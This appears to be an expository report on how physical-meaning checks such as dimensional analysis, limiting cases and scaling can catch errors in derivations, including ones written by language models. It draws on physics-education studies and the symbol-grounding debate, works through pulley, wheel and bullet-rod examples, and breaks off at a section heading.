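# Physical meaning as a check on mathematical derivations by AI

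## What it means for a symbol to carry physical meaning

A derivation in physics is a chain of equations that leads from accepted starting points, such as Newton's laws, to a result about some situation, for example how fast a cart speeds up or how much sunlight reaches a planet. A reader can look for mistakes by going through the algebra and asking whether each line follows from the one before. The reader can also do a physical check, which means working out what an equation implies for the situation and using knowledge of that situation to reject the equation if things could not behave that way.

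Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write derivations. They learn largely from text, and people often complain that the letters in their equations mean nothing to them. If that is right and it affects the results, their derivations should contain mistakes that a physicist with a feel for the situation would notice. Checking physical meaning might then help verify scientific work by AI. All of this depends on what it means for a letter to have physical meaning.

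### Letters that stand for measurements

*Making Meaning with Math in Physics* (Redish and Gupta, 2010) points out that y = mx + b, the equation of a straight line, has the same grammatical structure as v = v₀ + at, which gives the velocity v of an object that starts at velocity v₀ and accelerates at a constant rate a for a time t. Any rule of algebra that works on one works on the other. But someone who knows what the letters in the velocity equation stand for also knows things the equation doesn't state. The product of a and t must be a velocity, because it is added to v₀. If a is zero, the object keeps the velocity it had. If a and v₀ have opposite signs, the object slows down before it turns back. In this report, a symbol is grounded when its user ties it to a quantity in a situation and has expectations about how that quantity behaves.

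Physicists attach physical meaning to symbols so habitually that it can change their answer to a purely mathematical question. Edward Redish, in *Problem Solving and the Use of Math in Physics Courses* (2005), describes a puzzle he put to dozens of physicists. Suppose A(x, y) = K(x² + y²), where K is a constant. What is A(r, θ)? Almost all of them answered Kr². They recognized x² + y² as the squared distance from the origin and took r and θ to be the polar coordinates of the same point. A mathematician would object that A is a rule for squaring two inputs, adding them and multiplying by K, so the answer is K(r² + θ²). This looks absurd to a physicist because r² is an area and θ² is not, so they can't be added.

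The mathematician is right by the definition of a function. The physicist reaches a different answer because A stands for a physical quantity, such as the temperature at each point of a metal plate, and that temperature does not change when someone relabels the point. Redish describes this as physicists "loading" meaning onto symbols. Redish and Gupta, who tell the story with the metal plate, say they exaggerate both characters to make the contrast clear.

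A symbol's unit is part of its physical meaning. In *Using math in physics*, a series of papers for physics instructors, Redish (2020) says that a quantity has a unit when there is a procedure for assigning it a number and that number depends on an arbitrary standard, such as the length of the metre. Switching from metres to feet multiplies the number for every length by the same factor and the number for every area by the square of that factor, but leaves times unchanged. An equation between a length and a time could therefore hold under one choice of standard and fail under another, so it cannot state a fact about the world. This is why, in Redish's example, teachers allow 2.54 cm = 1 inch but forbid 3 cm = 3 seconds.

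The sign of a quantity also carries physical meaning, and an equation can be incomplete without it. Light falling on a metal can knock electrons loose. Einstein's equation for this effect is eV₀ = hf − Φ, where hf is the energy of one photon of frequency f, Φ is the energy needed to free the most weakly bound electron, and eV₀ is the energy the electron has left over. Redish told a class of engineering students that light of a certain wavelength frees no electrons, and asked what would happen at a longer wavelength. A longer wavelength means a lower frequency and less energy per photon, so there are still no electrons. Almost a quarter of the class answered that electrons would now come out. They reasoned that the right-hand side had been zero and that changing f would make it nonzero, so electrons must come out.

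There is little wrong with the algebra, but the students missed that the new value is negative and that the left-hand side is a kinetic energy, which cannot be negative. A physicist sees this and does not apply the equation. Writing the condition out in full would mean multiplying the right-hand side by a step function that equals zero whenever hf is smaller than Φ. Physicists leave this factor out because they know from what the letters mean when the equation applies, but anyone who works from the letters alone is using the wrong equation.

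These are teaching anecdotes, as Redish and Gupta say. Some survey evidence suggests that physicists value the habit. In *Sensemaking of physics equations*, Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicists at the University of Göttingen about five strategies for relating an equation to its situation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physicists' average agreement was 0.86 that the strategies are an indispensable tool for physicists and 0.74 that they play a role in their own research. But the sample was small and came from one faculty, and the survey measured what physicists think of the habit. Interviews that follow them through actual problems are better evidence of whether they have it.

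### Four checks

Four of these strategies matter most for testing a derivation.

A dimensional check tests whether both sides of an equation, and any terms added together, are the same kind of quantity, such as length, time or energy. For example, the buoyant force on a submerged body is ρgV, where ρ is the density of the fluid, g is the acceleration of free fall and V is the volume of fluid the body displaces. The units are kg/m³ times m/s² times m³, which gives kg·m/s², the unit of force, so the formula passes. The incorrect formula 4πρgV would also pass, because pure numbers have no units and a dimensional check cannot detect an extra factor of 4π.

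A limiting case is the form a result takes when some quantity becomes very small or very large. One can check the result by comparing this form with what must happen physically. When a body falls through a thick fluid, drag grows with its speed until it balances the weight, and from then on the speed hardly changes. If the drag is k times the speed, the velocity after a time t is gτ + (v₀ − gτ)e^(−t/τ), with τ = m/k. As t becomes very large, the exponential approaches zero and the velocity approaches mg/k, a constant that does not depend on the starting velocity v₀, as expected physically.

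A special case is a particular value of a variable for which the right answer can be known independently of the derived result. Suppose someone derives the acceleration of an object sliding down a slope of angle α with friction coefficient μ as g(sin α − μ cos α). At α = 90°, the slope is a vertical wall. Nothing presses the object against it, so there is no friction and the object falls freely with acceleration g, which is what the formula gives. Substituting α = 27° also produces a number, but this doesn't test the formula because, as Hofmann and colleagues remark, nobody knows beforehand what that number should be.

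Functional dependence is how a result changes, in direction and proportion, when one quantity in it changes. Hofmann and colleagues call this covariational analysis. Light from a small lamp spreads over a sphere whose area grows as the square of the distance, so at twice the distance the intensity should be a quarter as great. An exercise by Redish, from the same series for instructors, shows how this check differs from the dimensional one. Students see several candidate formulas for the force on a charge Q at a distance r from an electric dipole (a close pair of opposite charges) of strength p. One candidate is kQ³/(pr), where k is the constant in Coulomb's law. It has the dimensions of a force, but it must be wrong because p is in the denominator, so a stronger dipole would exert a weaker force.

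All four require the expectation to come from somewhere other than the equation under test, an easily overlooked condition that Hofmann and colleagues insist on. If an AI model derives a formula, takes a limit of it, and then writes an explanation of why the limit is reasonable, their agreement is very little evidence that the formula is correct.

Some checks are also harder to carry out than others. Hofmann and colleagues describe dimensional analysis as mostly algorithmic, since one follows a procedure once the dimensions of the symbols are known. The other checks require choosing a case, and a poor choice reveals little. For example, if g grows without bound in the formula for the falling body, the final speed does too, which is correct but uninformative. The Göttingen physicists rated limiting cases harder for students than dimensional analysis (0.51 against 0.30). The same gap would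 probably appear in a verifier, meaning a program or model that accepts or rejects a derivation or one of its steps, because checking units is easy to program, while choosing an informative limit and knowing what should happen there requires an understanding of physics.

### A block, a string and a hanging weight

A block of mass m₁ rests on a frictionless table. A light string runs from it over a frictionless pulley at the table's edge to a hanging block of mass m₂. The problem is to find the acceleration of the blocks after they are released. Redish recommends this problem, with a cart in place of the block on the table, for teaching limiting cases.

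The string does not stretch, so both blocks have the same acceleration a. The only horizontal force on the block on the table is the tension T in the string, which gives T = m₁a. Gravity pulls the hanging block down with a force m₂g and the string holds it back with T, which gives m₂g − T = m₂a. Adding the two equations removes T and leaves m₂g = (m₁ + m₂)a, so

a = m₂g/(m₁ + m₂).

In words, the weight of one block has to move the mass of both.

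Three facts about the acceleration are clear without this derivation. If m₂ goes to zero, nothing pulls on the string, so the acceleration must also go to zero. If m₁ goes to zero, the hanging block pulls nothing along, so it must fall freely with acceleration g. If the masses are equal, the weight of one block accelerates twice that block's mass, so the acceleration must be g/2.

Now suppose a student or a language model gives the acceleration as g/m₁. Its units are m/s² divided by kg, which are not units of acceleration, so the formula is wrong. Seeing this requires no knowledge of strings or pulleys.

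Suppose instead that the answer is m₁g/(m₁ + m₂), with the wrong mass in the numerator. The dimensions are right, and so is the equal-mass case, since swapping equal masses changes nothing. But as m₂ goes to zero, the formula approaches g, which would mean that a block on a level table accelerates sideways at g with nothing pulling it.

A harder case is m₂²g/(m₁² + m₂²). The squared masses cancel in the units, so the dimensions are right. The formula correctly goes to zero as m₂ goes to zero, goes to g as m₁ goes to zero, and gives g/2 for equal masses. The acceleration also rises with m₂ and falls with m₁, as it should. But for m₁ = 2 kg and m₂ = 1 kg the formula gives 1.96 m/s², and the correct value is 3.27 m/s².

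Checking how the acceleration depends on m₂ exposes the error in the formula with the squares. When m₂ is tiny compared with m₁, the total mass in motion is practically m₁. Doubling m₂ then doubles the pull and leaves the total mass almost unchanged, so the acceleration should double. With m₁ = 2 kg, increasing m₂ from 10 to 20 grams raises the acceleration from 0.049 to 0.097 m/s² in the correct formula. In the formula with the squares, it rises from 0.00025 to 0.00098 m/s², a fourfold increase.

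| Candidate for a | Dimensions | m₂ → 0 (should be 0) | m₁ → 0 (should be g) | m₁ = m₂ (should be g/2) | Doubling a very small m₂ (a should double) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₂g/(m₁ + m₂) | right | 0 | g | g/2 | doubles |
| g/m₁ | wrong | – | – | – | – |
| m₁g/(m₁ + m₂) | right | g | 0 | g/2 | hardly changes |
| m₂²g/(m₁² + m₂²) | right | 0 | g | g/2 | quadruples |

Replacing the squares with cubes or fourth powers would give formulas that pass and fail exactly the same tests, because dimensions alone force the answer to be g times some function of the ratio m₂/m₁. Each limit or special case fixes that function's value at one point, and the scaling check fixes its slope at one end, but infinitely many functions meet all of those conditions. For example, adding the term m₁m₂²(m₁ − m₂)g/(m₁ + m₂)⁴ to the correct formula produces one that passes every test in the table but gives 3.51 m/s²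 where the answer should be 3.27.

Nobody would write down that last formula by accident. Slips such as a swapped mass, a lost sign or a dropped factor are far more common than a set of wrong terms that happen to satisfy the checks together, and a handful of well-chosen checks will catch many of them. But some ordinary slips get through. The period of a pendulum of length l is 2π√(l/g). Hofmann and colleagues note that the formula correctly leaves out the mass and correctly grows with l, but that it would still do both with any other number in place of 2π. If the expectation behind a check is sound, failing the check shows that an equation is wrong, but passing it rules out only some of the possible errors and so does not prove the equation correct.

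### Three meanings of "no grounding"

People who say that a language model has no grounding may mean any of three things. They may mean that its symbols do not refer to anything, so the m₂ in its output does not refer to a mass. They may mean that it lacks knowledge of physical constraints, such as the fact that a block at rest with nothing pulling on it stays where it is. Or they may mean that it has this knowledge, and would state it if asked directly, but does not apply it during a derivation.

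The dispute about reference is the oldest of these. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, defined a symbol system as a set of tokens that explicit rules combine purely by their shape. School algebra is a fair example, since the rule for moving a term across the equals sign is the same whatever the term stands for. Harnad asked how such tokens could mean anything by themselves, and compared the problem to learning Chinese, as a first language, from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of unknown characters leads only to more strings, never to a thing in the world. Any meaning the tokens had would be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad proposed tying the elementary symbols to the senses through learned detectors for categories such as "horse".

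Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages by an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and then poses as one of the correspondents. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks for suggestions, it can only offer remarks that once followed similar words, because it has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object. Bender and Koller conclude that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn meaning. They also tried the octopus's hardest task, helping someone with a few sticks fend off a bear, on GPT-2, a language model of the time, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

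On the other side, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) observed that language models already gave often plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. (The vectors are the long lists of numbers that these models use in place of symbols.) The published version (2026) argues that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. In their own summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot as a source of selection. Where that training rewards factual accuracy, it preserves internal states that help the model get facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not infer that the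 model understands anything or has a mind.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that this history is borrowed, because a model's inner states owe their function to verbal performance that human raters approved, rather than to feeding and fleeing, as an animal's do. Others doubt that speakers need their own contact with the things they talk about. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two arguments for this view. The first is that the meaning of words like "quark" or "prime number" lies largely in their relations to other concepts, which can be learned from text. The second is that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without ever having perceived it, just by belonging to a community that uses the name. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand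 language in some non-trivial sense.

This dispute helps less than one might hope in judging whether a derivation is right. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would give itself away on practical questions, but as a prediction about language models, this has held up poorly. Cojocariu's scepticism leads to no such prediction. On that view, no test within language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of language, and a written derivation is a test within language. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, reaches a compatible conclusion while accepting that a model's states may well refer. Knowing what the states refer to is not enough to determine which new errors the system can detect and repair. That depends on whether evidence about the particular case can reach the system, as when a model runs code it has written and gets a failed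 test result.

Missing knowledge and unused knowledge both predict particular errors, and a quiz that Redish and Gupta describe shows how they differ. It concerned the electric field E at a point, which one finds by placing a small test charge q there and dividing the force F on it by q. Students were asked what happens to the field if −3q replaces q. The field stays the same, because the force changes by the same factor as the charge. More than half of nearly 200 students chose −E/3, because they had looked at E = F/q and replaced q without changing F. Their words referred to electric fields as much as anyone's do, and many of them could recite that the field is independent of the test charge, but most of those who answered wrongly had not thought to use that fact.

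The same question applies to a model that returns m₁g/(m₁ + m₂) for the two blocks. One test is to ask it separately what the block on the table does when nothing hangs from the string. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should get this wrong too, its mistakes should be most frequent in unfamiliar systems, and stating the missing fact in the prompt should help. If it has the knowledge but fails to apply it, it will answer correctly that the block stays put, and it may need only an instruction to try m₂ = 0 in its own formula, or a separate program that does so. A single wrong derivation looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires experiments that change the physical context but keep the algebra the same.

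## Interviews with physicists at work on problems

School courses in mathematical modelling often present it as a cycle in which students turn a situation into equations, manipulate the equations without thinking about the situation, then translate the result back and ask whether it makes sense. If physicists worked this way, physical meaning would matter only at the start and the end, and someone who didn't know what the letters stood for would do the same algebra in between. In *Empirical evidence of the inseparability of mathematics and physics in expert reasoning*, Zimmerman, Olsho and colleagues (2023) planned to study that middle stage by isolating the moments when physicists reason "purely mathematically" about a physics problem. They found almost none, and changed their research question to ask what the physicists were doing instead.

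### Fifteen physicists and three animations

The team individually interviewed ten graduate students and five faculty members at a research university in the Pacific Northwest and asked them to think aloud. Half of the students were still taking required courses, and the other half had moved fully into research. Each interview lasted 25 to 50 minutes. The participants watched short animations and drew a graph relating two quantities in each. In one, a spaceship flies past a planet at constant speed, and the graph should show the gravitational potential against the total distance the ship has travelled. Some participants got an equivalent version with an electric charge. In another, a drone flies along an arc, and the graph relates its height to its angle. In a third, a probe moves up the side of a column of liquid and measures the intensity of light.

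These tasks are harder than they sound, because the formulas physicists remember use other variables. Textbooks give the gravitational potential as a function of R, the distance from the planet. R shrinks and then grows as the ship flies past, while the distance travelled only grows.

One researcher then labelled each stretch of talk in the transcripts, conferring with the rest of the team between rounds. The label Quantity marked talk in which an expert introduced a quantity, gave it a symbol or discussed its mathematical structure. Task Context marked explicit references to the situation in the animation, and Models marked the use of a known physical law or a familiar function. The remark that "v_x is a constant and v_y is linear in t" counted as Quantity but not as Task Context, because it concerns the general equations of motion. When the same expert wondered how the angle changes "as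 we get towards the top", that counted as Task Context.

About three quarters of the time that experts spent on quantities, they were also talking about the task at hand. One expert chose the sign in the spaceship's formula by considering what the ship would do, and made the potential proportional to −1/R "because I want it to fall in". Objects move towards lower potential energy, and the minus sign makes the energy fall as R shrinks, so the planet attracts the ship instead of pushing it away, as it would with a plus sign.

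Others used the physical situation in the same way. On the light task, several doubted that a glass of water would dim a laser noticeably, so they imagined an ocean, where the light would eventually disappear. Most of those who decided that the liquid mattered then debated whether the intensity should fall linearly or exponentially. The ocean case is relevant to that choice because a linear decrease would reach zero at some depth and go negative below it. On the spaceship task, several experts noticed that a ship approaching a planet should speed up if its total energy stays constant, but the ship in the animation did not. They explained this by supposing that it braked on the way in and used an engine on the way out. This physical check revealed a puzzle in the set-up rather than a mistake in anyone's derivation.

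The three-quarters figure probably overstates how much physicists generally think about the physical situation. The participants had to graph what they saw in an animation, which is difficult to do without mentioning the situation it shows. Someone halfway through ten pages of algebra has less reason to mention it. Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim that their findings describe physics reasoning in every context, and they suggest repeating the study in more abstract areas such as quantum mechanics.

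### Playing with familiar formulas

For most of the remaining quarter, the experts set the animation aside and did algebra. Zimmerman and colleagues call this "mathematical riffing", after jazz musicians whose improvisation sounds random to an untrained ear but draws on long experience. The experts took a formula they already knew, adjusted it to see whether it would fit the new case, and regularly looked back at the task to check that the result made sense. They often said things like "What happens if..." as they worked.

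A faculty member whom the paper calls Ernest wrote the drone's height as h = h₀ − cx², where x is the horizontal position and c is a constant. He worried briefly that he was only assuming a quadratic, then reassured himself that "we said no air resistance, so we do know that for sure." He took the tangent of the angle to be the slope of the path, dh/dx, and began to rewrite this in terms of h. Then he saw a "messy formula" coming, gave up on it and drew a smooth curve.

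Zimmerman and colleagues rightly present Ernest as a productive riffer, since he quickly recognized that the formula would not help. But a strict reader would question two parts of his reasoning. A thrown ball follows a parabola when there is no air resistance, but a drone flies under power and can follow any arc, so some of the physical meaning Ernest gave his letters came from a different situation. He also gave the slope as minus c times x, although the derivative of −cx² is −2cx. He may have been letting the unspecified constant absorb the 2, as physicists often do, and the shape of a sketch doesn't depend on it. If c had a definite value, though, the same step would be an error. Neither a dimensional check nor a check at the top of the arc, where the slope is zero either way, could reveal it.

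Peyton, an early-career graduate student, started the drone problem with y = x tan θ and tried to eliminate time from a growing set of equations. Peyton remarked that "This looks messy" and "That must be wrong" but kept using the same model for most of the time on the task, so noticing a problem is evidently a separate skill from acting on it.

The early-career students riffed more than the others. Even without Peyton, who dominates the average, the remaining four spent 30% of their time riffing. Zimmerman and colleagues think more experienced physicists are quicker to abandon a model that leads nowhere. They warn that five students are too few to establish this, and that people who know they are in a study of experts may behave differently out of embarrassment.

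The researchers' larger claim, that there was almost no purely mathematical reasoning, depends on counting riffing as physical. They count it because the experts were manipulating velocities and heights from known laws and expected them to behave in certain ways. This is plausible for Ernest, who mentioned air resistance, but when someone silently rearranges terms, the person reading the transcript can only infer that the reasoning is physical. The researchers first tried a label for "physical reasoning" but dropped it because it applied everywhere, and the lead coder could not tell physical from mathematical reasoning even after long discussion. This could mean that the two are inseparable in physicists' heads, or that what physicists say aloud doesn't record their thinking in enough detail to separate them.

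### Whether experts read equations

An older account of expertise fits much of this behaviour without giving equations any meaning of their own. In this account, an expert recognizes the type of problem, recalls the principle that applies, its equation and the conditions for using it, and then does algebra. The expertise lies in knowing when to use the equation, and the expert never needs to ask why its symbols are arranged as they are.

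Bruce Sherin's *How Students Understand Physics Equations* (2001) analyses videotapes of university students solving physics problems. Sherin proposed that successful students learn "symbolic forms", each of which joins a pattern of symbols to a simple idea. They see v = v₀ + at as a starting amount plus a change, and two terms with opposite signs as competing influences.

The most telling evidence for this is that students can write equations nobody has taught them. Two of Sherin's students suspected that the coefficient of friction is smaller for heavier objects. They decided that it must have a constant part and a part that shrinks as the mass grows, so they wrote a sum of two terms with the mass in the denominator of the second. Knowing when to use textbook equations would not have helped them, because no textbook contains this one. The students translated their expectation into symbols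 fluently, but the equation is wrong because the expectation was wrong. In the standard account, the coefficient does not depend on the mass.

The interviews by Zimmerman and colleagues are less useful for deciding between the two pictures. Ernest's remark about air resistance is about when an equation applies, as the older picture predicts. Even the expert who wanted the ship to fall in may have remembered the minus sign and supplied the reason afterwards, since all the participants began by producing a formula or graph they already knew. But remembering the formula would not explain why so many of them questioned a ship that didn't speed up.

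In the older picture of expert problem solving, physicists match a problem to a stored type and do the algebra, which is close to what critics say language models do. If human experts mostly worked this way, a model's failure to read meaning in equations would not be much of a handicap.

### Mathematicians and students

Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that physicists attach physical meaning to variables in ways that mathematicians typically don't. Their 15 interviews cannot show this, because they included no mathematicians. In an earlier study, *Towards understanding and characterizing expert covariational reasoning in physics* (2019), the team gave ten physics graduate students lightly adapted tasks from a study of mathematicians and saw two behaviours that the mathematicians had not shown. But different research groups conducted the two sets of interviews, and the "expert mathematicians"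 were also graduate students, with some teaching experience, as *Identifying Covariational Reasoning Behaviors in Expert Physicists in Graphing Tasks* (2019) explains. In *Expert covariational reasoning resources in physics graphing tasks* (2023), which used a larger set of 25 interviews with physicists, the team took the similar view that frameworks from mathematics education describe only part of how physicists reason about changing quantities.

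In *Experts' understanding of partial derivatives using the Partial Derivative Machine*, Roundy, Dorko and colleagues (2014) compared two physicists, three engineers and two mathematicians. They gave each group a device made of a spring, strings and weights, and asked them to find ∂x/∂F_x, which is how much a string's position x changes per unit of the force F_x pulling on it. The physicists added weight, read off the movement and divided one by the other. They then tried a smaller weight to make sure the change had been small enough. The mathematicians puzzled over the symbol F_x until the interviewer told them F meant force. They kept looking for a formula for x, and one of them wondered whether they were supposed to find "a number", "a function" or "an expression".

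Notation explains part of this difference. In mathematics, a subscript x commonly marks a derivative, so the mathematicians had a good reason to misread F_x. Once they handled the machine, they reasoned about it well, clamping one string and pulling on the other to work out which weights affected x. They attached meaning to the letters as soon as they knew what they referred to. The physicists needed less help, and they accepted a measured ratio as a derivative without waiting for a function to differentiate.

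Students sometimes mix mathematics and physics as the experts do. Czocher (2016), in *Introducing Modeling Transition Diagrams as a Tool to Connect Mathematical Modeling*, followed four engineering students through a term of differential equations. They checked their work against the situation they were modelling early and often, although the standard modelling cycle puts this step last. Serbin and Wawro (2022), in *The Inextricability of Students' Mathematical and Physical Reasoning in Quantum Mechanics Problems*, found that advanced physics students who solved problems successfully also moved between mathematical and physical reasoning in ways the cycle does not predict.

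Both results are about tasks in which people had to build or use a model of something physical, and neither shows that combining physical and mathematical ideas caused the success. Advanced training doesn't automatically teach people to combine them, either. Keebaugh, Marshman and Singh studied undergraduate and graduate quantum mechanics students working on degenerate perturbation theory, a method for finding how a small disturbance changes the energies of a system with several states of the same energy. Many struggled to combine the physical and mathematical ideas. Their reasoning was coherent from step to step but inconsistent as a whole, a mistake that someone checking each line of a derivation separately could easily miss.

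### Theorists on their own research

In *Making expert processes visible*, Verostek, Griston and colleagues (2022) asked 11 theoretical physicists from five colleges and universities to talk through a research project they had recently finished. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and went over the project several times in increasing detail. The researchers focused on two activities, making assumptions and using analogies, and found 128 mentions of assumptions.

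In eight of the interviews, an assumption about the physical system determined what mathematics the theorist used. In six, a mathematical step changed what the model could describe. One theorist, whom the paper calls Dr. Agarwal, had read an article about how stars and gas in galaxies relate to the acceleration there. She noticed that its formula held only if the gravitational field had no curl, meaning roughly that it doesn't circulate. This is the case for a spherical galaxy, but many galaxies are discs. When the interviewers asked when in the project she had started doing mathematics, she named this moment and called the two "almost inseparable". She had found a limit on where the formula applies, which someone checking only the algebra would have had no reason to look for.

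Dr. Dunn, an astrophysicist, described having to change a theory because of what it meant physically. He was trying to explain how large objects in space get their magnetic fields, and realized that the field in his theory would grow without limit unless something stopped it. This led him to describe the field as two-dimensional instead of treating it as one-dimensional lines.

Dunn also used physical checks before there was a derivation to test. *Making expert cognitive processes visible* (2022), a companion paper on how the theorists planned their projects, quotes his rule "follow the energy". If a proposed mechanism doesn't have enough energy to produce the field, he does no detailed work on it. He also made a rough estimate of how long turbulence takes to spread a magnetic field through the sun. The coefficient for this spreading has units of length squared divided by time, so dividing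 the square of the relevant length by the coefficient gives a time. Dunn compared that time with how long the sun's field takes to reverse, and went ahead because the two were reasonably close.

When predictions disagreed with observations, physicists could not always tell where the error was. Dr. Garcia's predictions for a new type of laser did not match the measurements, and he had to ask whether the theory was wrong or the experiment had been done badly. He might have left an important process out of the theory, in which case all of his algebra could still have been correct.

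The same theorists also showed that it can be useful to ignore what symbols stand for. In seven interviews, they borrowed methods from a system that shared only its mathematics with their own. Agarwal found that the equations for steady magnetic fields also described her galaxies, and summed up the principle as "same equation, same solution". Garcia got the idea for his laser, which works with mechanical vibrations, when he opened an optics textbook and saw an equation he had been struggling with in an unrelated project. After borrowing a method, physicists still have to work out what each symbol means in the new system.

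The theorists' accounts are all recollections, and Verostek and colleagues point out that people may misremember how a project went or may never have been aware of what they were doing. The interviewers also asked about completed projects, so they heard about problems that the theorists had overcome. They would not have heard about a physical mistake that a theorist never noticed.

### A wheel that defeated twenty professors

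None of these studies counted how many errors the physicists caught or missed. Chandralekha Singh's experiment in *When physical intuition fails* (2016) comes closer, because the problem had a right answer. Singh gave twenty physics professors a problem in which a spinning wheel drops onto a horizontal floor, slips for a while and then rolls without slipping. The professors were asked how the wheel's final speed depends on the coefficient of friction μ between the wheel and the floor.

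Let the wheel have mass m, radius r and initial angular speed ω₀, and let I be its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to change its spin. While the wheel slips, friction pushes it forward with a force μmg, so after a time t its speed is v = μgt. The same force slows the spin to ω = ω₀ − μmgrt/I. Slipping stops when v = rω, which happens at

t = ω₀r / [μg(1 + mr²/I)].

Putting this time into v = μgt cancels μ and leaves

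v_f = ω₀r / (1 + mr²/I).

The final speed does not depend on friction at all. Doubling the friction doubles the push but halves the time for which it acts.

None of the professors gave the correct answer, that friction makes no difference. Eight thought more friction would make the wheel roll faster, seven thought slower, and five did not commit to an answer. Most considered either the size of the force or how long it acts, but not both. Of 67 introductory students who answered the same question in a quiz, seven got it right, but only one gave a sound reason.

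As in the other interviews, the professors used physical checks. Many considered limiting cases, and the limit of zero friction misled several of them. Without friction, the wheel slips forever and never moves forward, so three professors inferred that more friction must mean a higher final speed. But the frictionless wheel never rolls, so it has no final rolling speed. With any friction above zero, however small, the wheel eventually reaches the same v_f, and only the time it takes grows without bound as μ shrinks. The professors who reasoned from the frictionless floor treated what happens at exactly zero friction as the value the formula approaches as friction goes to zero, but the two can differ.

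A sound physical argument gives the wheel's final speed. Friction acts along the floor, through the point where the wheel first touched down, so it exerts no torque about that point. The wheel's angular momentum about that point therefore stays constant, which determines its final speed regardless of the amount of friction. More than half of the professors mentioned a conservation principle, but none could work out how to apply it.

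Singh first asked these professors for their intuition and did not ask them to check a derivation. Only three tried to calculate the answer, and the conversations lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Singh believes that their systematic approach would have led them to the solution with more time. But several were surprised to learn that friction drops out of the formula, and one found it very counter-intuitive that a wheel on ice would end up as fast as one on a rough floor. If a reviewer with the same expectations were shown the correct formula and asked whether it made physical sense, they might reject it.

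Physicists who deliberately check formulas against their physical expectations allow for either being wrong. *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (Eichenlaub and Redish, 2018) describes a routine for testing a formula in extreme cases, one variable at a time. If the formula and the expectation disagree, the next step is to find out which is wrong.

A physicist's expectation is more trustworthy when the physicist has experience with that kind of system. Singh asked five of the professors whether the final speed of a block with a bullet lodged in it depends on how long the bullet takes to stop inside the block. All five answered correctly that it does not, because momentum is conserved. The wheel problem is the rotational version of this one. The professors knew the physics in both cases, but they had seen bullet-and-block problems many times and had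 rarely thought about wheels that slip.

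## Studies of whether students catch errors by checking meaning

Singh's professors had to predict a result without seeing a formula. Giving people a wrong formula and seeing whether they notice is a more direct test of whether they catch errors by checking physical meaning. Kuo, Hull and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Sensemaking as Seeking Coherence between Calculations and Concepts*, did this in the final exam of an introductory university course taken mostly by engineering students.

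### A bullet and a rod

A rod of length L and mass M hangs from a frictionless pivot at its top end. A bullet of mass m, flying horizontally at speed v, hits the middle of the rod and stays in it. Kuo and colleagues told the students that a classmate had found the rod's angular speed just after the impact to be

ω = 3Mv/(2mL),

and asked whether this was plausible. The students had to explain their reasoning without solving the problem themselves.

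The formula passes a dimensional check, because the mass units cancel and v/L has the units of angular speed. But according to the formula, a heavier rod would swing faster and a heavier bullet would make it swing more slowly, both of which are backwards. The bullet's speed after the impact, ωL/2 or 3Mv/(4m), would also be absurd. With the exam's values of 1.8 kg for the rod, 400 g for the bullet and 100 m/s for the bullet's initial speed, the bullet would speed up to about 338 m/s by hitting a rod at rest. Only these two arguments, about the effect of the masses and the bullet's final speed, led students to a valid rejection of the formula.

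Three parallel sections of the course took the exam. A theoretical physicist taught the control section in the usual way. Two education researchers each taught one of the other sections, using exercises in which students had to reconcile calculations with physical expectations. One researcher was experienced, and the other was teaching a large lecture course for the first time. The analysis covered 72 students in the control section, 134 in the experienced researcher's section and 118 in the other researcher's.

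Students in both of the researchers' sections were more likely than the control students to reject the formula for a valid reason (p < 0.001 for the experienced teacher and p = 0.005 for the newcomer). The test statistics correspond to correlations of about 0.25 and 0.20 between a student's section and a correct judgement, so the training made a modest difference. On the exam's ordinary problems, the experienced teacher's students did about as well as the control group, and the newcomer's did somewhat worse. Skill at spotting wrong formulas therefore seems partly separate from skill at deriving correct ones.

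The comparison has weaknesses. Students were not randomly assigned to sections, and only 56% of the control students agreed to take part, compared with 94% of the others. The researchers' students had earned credit for this kind of reasoning in earlier exams, so they had more reason to expect credit for it again. Every student saw an incorrect formula, so the study didn't measure how many would have rejected a correct one.

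The error was also an easy one to catch. The angular momentum about the pivot is mvL/2 before the impact and (ML²/3 + mL²/4)ω after it, so the correct answer is

ω = 6mv/[(4M + 3m)L].

A student who forgot that the bullet adds to the rod's inertia would get ω = 3mv/(2ML), which is the classmate's formula with the masses swapped. Here ω rises with the bullet's mass and falls with the rod's, and the bullet slows down, so the formula passes both of the students' tests. With the exam's numbers, it gives 33 radians per second instead of the correct 29. The error becomes clear when the bullet is far heavier than the rod. The bullet should then hardly slow down, so ω should approach 2v/L, but in this formula ω grows without bound as the bullet's mass increases.

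On another exam question, students who did the calculation were far more successful than those who relied on physical reasoning alone. Two equal masses, joined by a small explosive, fly through the air, and an explosion at the top of their path stops one and doubles the speed of the other. Students had to say whether the total mechanical energy changes. It increases, because half the mass at twice the speed has twice the kinetic energy (2.5 joules against 1.25). Only 19% of the students who relied on physical reasoning alone got this right with a sound reason. About half of them said the energy stays the same, often because they thought that "energy is always conserved" or that one mass must gain what the other loses. The experienced teacher's students did better than the control group because more of them calculated.

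### How often students check without a prompt

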